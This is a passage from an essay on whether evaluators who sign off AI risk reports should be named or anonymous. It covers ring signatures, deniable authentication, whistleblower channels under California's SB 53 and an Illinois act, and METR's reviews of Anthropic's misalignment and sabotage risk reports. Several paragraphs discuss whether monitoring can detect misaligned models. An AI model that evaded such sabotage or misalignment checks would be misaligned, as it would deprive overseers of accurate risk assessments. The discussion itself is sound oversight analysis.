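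The reviewers receive a nearly complete version of the report, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They must keep confidential information secret but can otherwise criticise the report or the company freely. They also assess whether Anthropic redacted too much from the public version. The policy requires a review only if the Trust asks for one, or if the report covers models that can greatly accelerate AI research and its redactions prevent outsiders from judging the conclusions. It doesn't require individual reviewers to sign.

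These rules would be hard to enforce if the reviewer were anonymous. Anthropic could check for conflicts before adding people to a ring, but outsiders would have to trust that check. If Anthropic names the reviewer, a rival or a reporter can find a conflict that the company missed.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a judgement of this kind on 20 October 2026. It reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

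A bare endorsement of "the risk is low" would have hidden most of this. An anonymous reviewer could have written the same criticisms, but readers would have had trouble knowing how seriously to take the claim that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR came to think this after seeing examples missing from the public version. Outsiders can't check those examples, so they have to rely on METR's competence and honesty. Because METR is named, they can compare this judgement with its other work and hold it to account if the judgement proves wrong. Signing as an organisation also exposes individual employees less than a personal signature would.

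### The case against naming

Auditors under pressure chose stricter limits in DeZoort and colleagues' experiment, which could reflect better work or self-protection. Studdert and colleagues (2005) surveyed 824 Pennsylvania specialists in fields with a high risk of lawsuits, and 93% said they sometimes practised defensive medicine, such as ordering unnecessary tests to protect themselves from being sued. A named safety evaluator might similarly demand more tests than a model needs. Extra caution may be welcome when an error could kill many people, but unnecessary tests take time that evaluators could spend on a real danger.

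The FRONTIER Act could encourage this. Under the July text, a verification organisation can lose its licence if a model it approved turns out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. The safest strategy for a lead partner might therefore be to list every conceivable weakness, even though a long list makes it harder for the developer to see which ones matter.

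Naming can also discourage people from taking on the hardest cases. Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for individual heart surgeons in the early 1990s. Schneider and Epstein (1996) surveyed doctors there, and 63% of the surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients, while 59% of the cardiologists said it had become harder to find surgeons for such patients. An AI expert who fears having their name linked to a disaster might likewise prefer to evaluate weak models, leaving the most dangerous ones to whoever worries least about their reputation.

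The pool of qualified evaluators is small, so each refusal matters. To reassure them, the July text protects verification organisations from lawsuits over catastrophic harm unless a victim proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. This makes it easier to recruit verifiers, but it also removes much of the accountability that a signature is supposed to create. The clause doesn't mention the partner who signs, so a cautious partner would want a lawyer's opinion before signing.

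A name can also direct blame at someone with little power. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Federal investigators found that Uber's poor safety culture had contributed, but prosecutors charged only the human safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of probation. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

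The same could happen to a member of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, whose advice the company's leadership can reject. If the group recommended a launch under heavy pressure and the model then caused an accident, the company could conveniently blame the members whose names were published. A named sign-off should therefore come from someone with the power to refuse, and the record should show who overruled whom.

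That argument applies to people who approve a model, but much less to employees who object. The June 2024 text of SB 1047 required a senior officer's signature, but it also required developers to let employees report violations anonymously inside the company and to update them monthly on what the company had done about the report.

A named executive can be punished for trying to identify an anonymous critic. In 2016 Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, tried to find out who had written an anonymous letter about a senior employee the bank had recently hired. UK banking rules made him personally accountable for his conduct, and in 2018 regulators fined him £642,430.

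## When does permanent anonymity protect, and when does it become a liability?

The person who wrote to Barclays was criticising a decision. Anonymity creates a different problem when the unknown person approved a decision that later causes harm.

Suppose twelve evaluators at an AI developer have access to all the tests behind a Risk Report. In March one of them signs the statement "I have checked the tests behind claim 3, and the report includes every result," using a plain ring signature that lists all twelve. The company launches the model. In September somebody uses the model to shut down a hospital's network, and investigators discover that the report left out the tests in which the safeguards failed. The investigators can learn from the signature only that it was made with one of the twelve keys. How much this hinders them depends on why the statement was false.

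### A lie

Suppose Alice knew about the missing tests when she signed. Investigators can search the company's logs and messages and question all twelve evaluators, so they may find her. If they don't, nobody can sanction her or stop her from endorsing the next report. Her eleven colleagues could still identify her by elimination, but only if they were all honest with one another.

Punishing the whole ring would be a poor substitute. If the company took $120,000 from the team's bonuses in equal shares, Alice would lose $10,000 and eleven innocent people would lose $110,000 in total. Alice might have gained more than $10,000 from the launch.

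The company may still be liable. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. A company that had published Alice's endorsement could argue that it believed her. The state's lawyers would then want to ask her what she had told her managers, but they wouldn't know that she was the signer.

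An opener independent of management would help most here, but only if the scheme included one when Alice signed. Opening the signature would show that her key made it. Investigators would still need logs or notes to show that she knew the statement was false.

### A hidden conflict of interest

Now suppose the ring consisted of eight outside reviewers, and one of them, Ben, hadn't disclosed that he was married to a manager at the developer. Investigators can check all eight for conflicts of interest without knowing who signed. If none of them has a conflict, the signer had none either. But if they discover Ben's marriage, they can't tell whether he was the signer. If they think he was three times as likely to endorse the model as each of the others, the chance that he signed is 3/(3 + 7), or 30%. Ben can't prove that he didn't sign, even if he didn't, and the other seven can't restore confidence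 in the endorsement.

As a simple precaution, everyone in the ring could publish a declaration of interests under their own name before anyone signs. Journalists and rivals could check the declarations. If Ben's was false, the company could sanction him for that, whether or not he signed the endorsement.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which became law in July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. As under the FRONTIER Act, the audit report must list the people involved and their conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. An anonymous auditor couldn't meet these requirements, though they don't apply to an employee's endorsement.

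### A stolen key

A thief who copied Ben's private key in February could have made the March endorsement. If Ben discovers and reports the theft in May, readers have to doubt every signature since February whose ring includes him. If there were forty of these and only one was forged, neither Ben nor the investigators could tell which one.

With a linkable ring signature, Ben could calculate his tag and point to the forgery. If each question had its own label, he could do this without revealing what he had signed on other questions.

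An opener could make things worse for Ben by naming him as the signer, because the thief used his key. He would then need evidence of the theft to clear himself. A guilty signer could also invent a theft, so investigators should give much more weight to a report made before the accident than to one made after it. Hardware that never releases the private key would make both a real theft and a false claim of theft less plausible.

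### Pressure from management

Suppose Alice's manager told her that her promotion depended on her endorsement. If he watched her sign, the ring hid her from everyone except him. He could also have recognised her signature without watching, by giving her an unusual phrase to include or the random numbers for her software to use.

The ring protects Alice better if the manager can only ask for endorsements and wait. If he asks all twelve evaluators and receives nine endorsements, he can't tell who refused, so Alice can refuse and let him think she complied. She loses this protection if he insists on twelve endorsements from twelve different keys.

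After the accident, Alice can tell investigators about the pressure. But under a plain ring signature she can't prove the endorsement was hers, so the manager can claim somebody else gave it freely. If an opener identifies her, she may take the blame for his decision. She would be safer if she had sent a dated account of the pressure to an outside body when it happened and if the scheme let her claim her signature later.

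Estonia lets people who vote online vote again before the deadline and counts only the last vote, so someone who voted under pressure can change the vote in private. A committee could do the same with linkable endorsements, but whoever collected them would have to keep the tags secret. Otherwise, a manager who had watched Alice sign could see that she had replaced her endorsement.

### An honest change of mind

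Suppose instead that Alice signed honestly and in June found a bug in the tests. She can publish a second statement with a plain ring signature, "I withdraw my endorsement," but so could Ben, who never endorsed anything, so readers can't tell a real withdrawal from a colleague's objection. If Alice comes forward by name, they have to take her word that she was the signer.

A linkable scheme solves this if she uses the same label both times. In the earlier small example, her tag was 16, and only her key can produce another valid signature with that tag.

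She can also prepare to withdraw her endorsement later when using a plain ring signature. Her software creates a new key pair for this one endorsement, and she includes the public key in the text she signs. She can later sign a withdrawal with the private key, and anyone can check that it came from the endorser without learning who she is.

The same key would let Alice answer investigators' questions after the accident without giving her name. This would help an honest signer, but a dishonest one could delete the private key. Alice also has to hide the key well, because anyone who finds it on her laptop will know what she signed.

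### Anonymous endorsements beside a named approval

Supporters of anonymous endorsements might reply that a company needn't rely on them alone. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would still approve each Risk Report, and the endorsements would only give them and the public more information. The two executives would then answer for the decision, even if nobody ever found out who had endorsed the report.

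This is mostly right, but the endorsements could weaken the named approval. An executive who launched a dangerous model could say that thirty experts had agreed with the decision, and a court might be persuaded by that number that the executive had acted reasonably. Prosecutors could question the finance chiefs who Richard Scrushy said had deceived him, but they couldn't question thirty unknown endorsers.

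It is also unclear why an endorser needs anonymity, since management wants the endorsement. Some experts may fear harassment. Others may mainly want to avoid blame if they turn out to be wrong, which a named sign-off is supposed to prevent.

The better argument for anonymity is that it lets people decline to sign, so a low number of signatures can be a warning. But the public can recognise the warning only if it knows how many people the company asked. "Seven of our evaluators endorse this model" would sound reassuring to somebody who didn't know the company had asked twelve.

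Anonymous endorsements can usefully supplement a named approval if the company publishes how many people it asked as well as how many agreed. The executives should also have to justify the launch without relying on the endorsements, and they should face the same penalties as if there had been none. If these conditions aren't met, the company would do better to ask a few experts to sign by name.

### A reader objects to a redaction

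Anonymity suits objections better, especially those that other people can check. The public version of Anthropic's Risk Report is a good example.

Anthropic calls a report "significantly redacted" if the public version omits information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important for judging the overall risk, so that a reader couldn't meaningfully assess the conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that a report is significantly redacted. Under the policy, employees who see the full report "will be in a position to raise concerns" if they think it is. Anthropic seems to rely on them to speak up, but the policy doesn't require them to.

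Suppose the public version calls the risk of sabotage low and blacks out the next sentence. Alice has read that sentence and knows the testers completed only a tenth of the planned tests. She signs a statement using a ring of 200 readers: "The third redaction on page 40 hides a fact that readers need in order to judge the sabotage result."

If the directory is accurate, her signature proves that the key of somebody with access to the full report signed this text. It doesn't prove that the redaction is misleading, or that any of the other 199 readers agree. But because Alice gives the exact place, other people can check:

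| Who | What they can check |
| --- | --- |
| The public | The signature, whether there is a redaction at that place, and any reason Anthropic gives for it |
| The Board and the Trust | The hidden sentence itself |
| An external reviewer | The hidden sentence, with freedom to publish an opinion that doesn't reveal it |

External reviewers are especially useful here because the public can know who they are. They check for excessive redaction and say whether any redaction is material to their disagreements with the report. METR has done related work several times. It received both redacted and unredacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and it saw an unredacted version of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 before publishing its review in March 2026 (METR, 2026).

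METR has also been willing to disagree in public. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report didn't adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. Such a reviewer could use Alice's anonymous objection to decide where to look, then publish a judgement under its own name.

### What Alice still can't reveal

A ring signature may stop Anthropic from finding out who revealed a secret, but it doesn't make revealing it lawful. The company may have redacted the sentence because of export controls, national security rules or a contract, or to protect the public. Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from publicly raising safety concerns, so Alice can criticise the redaction, but she still has a duty to keep the sentence confidential.

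She can tell some people more. SB 53 bars developers from using contracts to stop certain employees from giving information to California's Attorney General or a federal authority. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals either a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law's rules for developers. This protection doesn't extend to telling the public.

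The same law lets a developer redact the documents it publishes to comply with it, for reasons such as protecting trade secrets or public safety. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as those reasons allow, and keep the original information for five years. If the Risk Report is one of those documents, the Attorney General could compare the published version with the original long after Alice objected.

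Alice may also want to prove later that she knew what the redaction hid. She should add a long random string to the missing words, publish a hash of the result, and give the string only to people who are allowed to read the full report. If she hashed the words alone and they were just a percentage, anyone could hash every whole number from 0 to 100 and see which one matched.

### Reporting channels that already exist

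Alice can complain anonymously without a ring signature. Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy with or without giving their names. The company promises to investigate promptly, protect reporters from retaliation and update the Board every quarter, including on reports it couldn't substantiate. In March 2026 it published a revised reporting policy that added channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

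AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes the earlier version. Staff submitted complaints through a NAVEX tool, and by default these went to the Responsible Scaling Officer. An objection to a redaction in a report would therefore have gone to one of the two people who had approved that report. Staff can now choose the recipients, and the options include an executive who doesn't report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer's conduct, the recipients must include a Board member.

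AIWI also cites SEC figures showing that in 2021, 75% of successful whistleblowers had first reported inside their company, as had 95% of those in the retaliation cases the SEC documented. The two figures come from different groups, but if they described the same population, people who reported internally first would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who didn't. The real ratio could be quite different. Still, an employer can only retaliate against somebody it knows or suspects, which is a good reason to want an internal channel that is really anonymous.

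State law now requires such a channel:

| Arrangement | Who can use the anonymous channel? | What can they report through it? | Who learns of the report? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's policy | Staff | Possible breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy | The chosen recipient, and the Board through quarterly updates |
| SB 53, for large developers | "Covered employees" | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law's rules for developers | Officers and directors every quarter, except any whom the report accuses |
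| Illinois act, for large developers | "Covered employees" | The same kind of danger, or a violation of the act | The same as under SB 53 |

Both laws define a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents, which include deaths caused by loss of control of a model. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that this could mean a large share of the staff, including everyone in information security, or only a few members of a safety team. Someone in the legal department might read the full Risk Report and not be covered. Employees who aren't covered can still report violations of the law under California's general whistleblower rules, and LawAI thinks they can most likely use the anonymous channel to do so.

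Contractors are in a weaker position, although developers often use them to test models. According to a California State Assembly analysis, one of the bill's amendments removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

An employee needs only a good-faith belief to send an anonymous report through California's channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected against retaliation. LawAI notes that someone who meets only the lower standard has no retaliation claim under that section if they are identified. The Labor Commissioner can fine an employer up to $10,000, which is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The employee can also sue. Once they show that their report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

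A plain ring signature could make that lawsuit harder. If a manager guesses correctly that Alice made the objection and fires her, she has to show that the protected report was hers. Her own testimony might be enough, but a signature she could claim would be much better evidence. If the manager wrongly guesses Ben, California's general law may still help him, because it also covers employees whose employer believes they reported a violation.

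The Illinois act takes effect on 1 January, according to StateScoop. It also protects employees who report to the state's emergency management agency, but it doesn't create a right to sue, so employees would have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act. The act seems to contain a drafting mistake, because it exempts employees' reports "made under Section 30" from freedom of information requests, but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20. A cautious employee might want a lawyer's opinion on whether the exemption covers her report before she puts her name on it.

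Sayidali, Ganz and Koch favour Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026). The bill would go further than California's law by protecting warnings of a "substantial and specific" danger without requiring a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A similar amendment to the annual defence bill would also cover contractors. Both were still proposals in August 2026. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that efforts to pass binding AI safeguards stalled in Congress the following month.

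### What does proof of membership add?

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Jacob Hilton and Daniel Kokotajlo, signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It called for a "verifiably anonymous process" for raising concerns with a company's board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. The signers accepted that staff should try such a process first once it existed, but wanted them to remain free to warn the public until then.

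Six of the letter's thirteen signers were anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Readers could not check that these six were real employees. Linkable ring signatures over a reliable list of staff could have shown that four different OpenAI employees had signed.

The signers didn't define "verifiably anonymous". An employee would presumably want to verify that nobody running the process could identify her. She has to trust an ordinary hotline's operator and whoever keeps its logs, but she or an expert she trusts can check the mathematics of a ring signature. She still has to send the report without revealing where it came from.

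The recipient wants to verify that the report comes from an insider. Suppose a regulator gets 1,000 anonymous reports a year about AI developers, only 20 of them from insiders, and that half the insiders' reports and 1% of the others are correct. The regulator would have to investigate all 1,000 to find about 20 real problems. If the insiders used ring signatures, the regulator could start with their 20 reports and find ten of the problems. It would still have to investigate the rest to find the other ten.

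An internal channel could check membership by asking staff to log in, but the login would identify them. A ring signature proves that the signer is a member without revealing which one. If Alice includes a one-time public key, the company can also send her the monthly updates that SB 53 requires by encrypting them to that key and posting them where any employee can download them.

Speaking under one's own name can still achieve things that proof of membership can't. Lau and colleagues report that an Anthropic researcher resigned publicly in September 2026 with a warning about existential risk from AI, and that the warning went viral. But an employee can resign only once, and the company loses a useful critic each time.

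### Convincing a regulator who can't convince anyone else

A ring signature is permanent, and anyone can check it. If Alice sends one to a regulator, it might leak to the press, or the company might obtain it in a lawsuit and start looking for her. She may prefer to convince the regulator without leaving proof that would convince anybody else.

Naor, in *Deniable Ring Authentication*, describes a way to do this through a live exchange of messages. Every member of the ring needs a public encryption key, but the regulator doesn't need a key at all. Suppose the ring is again Ben, Alice and Carla, and Alice has sent the regulator her objection anonymously. They continue as follows:

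1. The regulator picks a secret random number, say 9. It encrypts the objection together with this number three times, once with each member's public key, and sends Alice all three results.
2. Alice decrypts hers and finds the 9. She splits it into three random parts that add up to 9, such as 4, 10 and 6 (which make 20, or 9 mod 11). She encrypts one part with each member's key and sends these back.
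3. The regulator reveals the 9 and the random values it used for encryption. Alice repeats the encryptions to check that all three contained the same objection and the same number.
4. If they did, Alice reveals her three parts and the random values she used. The regulator checks that the parts add up to 9 and match what she sent in step 2.

The regulator is convinced because Alice had to fix her three parts before the regulator revealed the 9. Only someone who could decrypt one of the first three messages would have known what the parts should add up to. An outsider would have to guess, and would almost never succeed with numbers of realistic size.

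The check in step 3 protects Alice. A dishonest regulator could encrypt 9 for Ben, 5 for Alice and 2 for Carla to see which number came back. Alice would notice that the numbers differ and stop before revealing her parts.

Afterwards, the regulator can't use the record of the exchange to prove that an insider took part. It chose the 9, so it could have made up the three parts and written both sides of the conversation itself. Naor's proof also covers a regulator that breaks the rules. Without any help from a ring member, someone could produce a convincing record by running the regulator's program as far as step 3 to learn the number, rewinding it to just after step 1, and continuing with parts that add up correctly.

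The protection applies only after the exchange is over. A company lawyer who watched it live, and was sure that the regulator hadn't shared the secret number, would be convinced too. Alice is protected against a leaked file, but much less against a trusted regulator who tells a court what happened, because the court may believe the regulator's account.

The method also requires a two-way anonymous connection between Alice and the regulator, and its messages grow with the ring. For 200 readers with 3,072-bit RSA keys, the encrypted messages in each of the first two steps would total about 77 kilobytes. If her employer has copies of everyone's private keys and is working with the regulator, the two can use different numbers in step 1 and decrypt the parts in step 2 to see whose number Alice received. Naor's longer version, with six messages instead of four, prevents this.

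Several objectors can use a version in which the regulator splits the secret number so that, for example, any three of the twelve evaluators can recover it together. One of them has to speak for the group, and the others must trust that person to keep them anonymous.

Deniability is also inconvenient for an honest regulator, because it needs evidence it can show to a judge if it wants to fine the company. But it can use Alice's message to decide which documents to request, and the unredacted originals that California makes developers keep would be much better evidence than anything she signed.

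### False, malicious and indiscreet objections

Objectors can be wrong too, and some may be dishonest. An evaluator who resents Ben could sign the statement "Ben deleted the failed tests" as one of a ring of twelve. Ben couldn't question his accuser, sue them for defamation or show that they had a grudge. The other ring members might also resent being listed as possible accusers, and Naor acknowledges that being drafted into a ring may disturb many people.

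The company should treat an anonymous objection as a reason to look for evidence, never as evidence against a person. Suppose an anonymous signer accuses an employee, Ben, of deleting tests. If the company finds in its logs that he did, the accuser's identity hardly matters. If it doesn't, Ben shouldn't suffer any consequences. A claim that nobody can check, such as "Ben privately admits that the model is dangerous," deserves very little weight when it's anonymous.

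Even if the company can check every objection, doing so takes time. If each takes a week to investigate and one in ten is right, the company needs ten weeks of work for every real problem it finds. That is worthwhile if the problem could kill people, but one malicious employee could send dozens of objections to delay a launch. Linkable signatures with a separate label for each report would let the company accept only one objection per person per report, or investigate each person's first objection before any others. A person with several real concerns could put them all in one statement.

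A breach of secrecy is harder to remedy because checking can't undo it. Suppose a reader tries to show that a redaction is misleading by publishing the hidden passage, and the passage explains how to get around the model's safeguards against helping to build biological weapons. A plain ring signature could hide this person's identity permanently. An opener would deter some people from publishing such material, but it would also deter honest objectors who don't trust the opener. Sending objections to the Board or a regulator before publishing them would reduce the danger without identifying anyone, but nobody can force an anonymous signer to take that step.

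If the company can't identify the leaker, it will probably try to prevent the next leak by showing the full report to fewer people. Anthropic's policy sets a minimum of 200 readers, but the company can change the policy with its Board's approval. Far fewer readers might then be able to notice the next misleading redaction, and each would be easier to identify.
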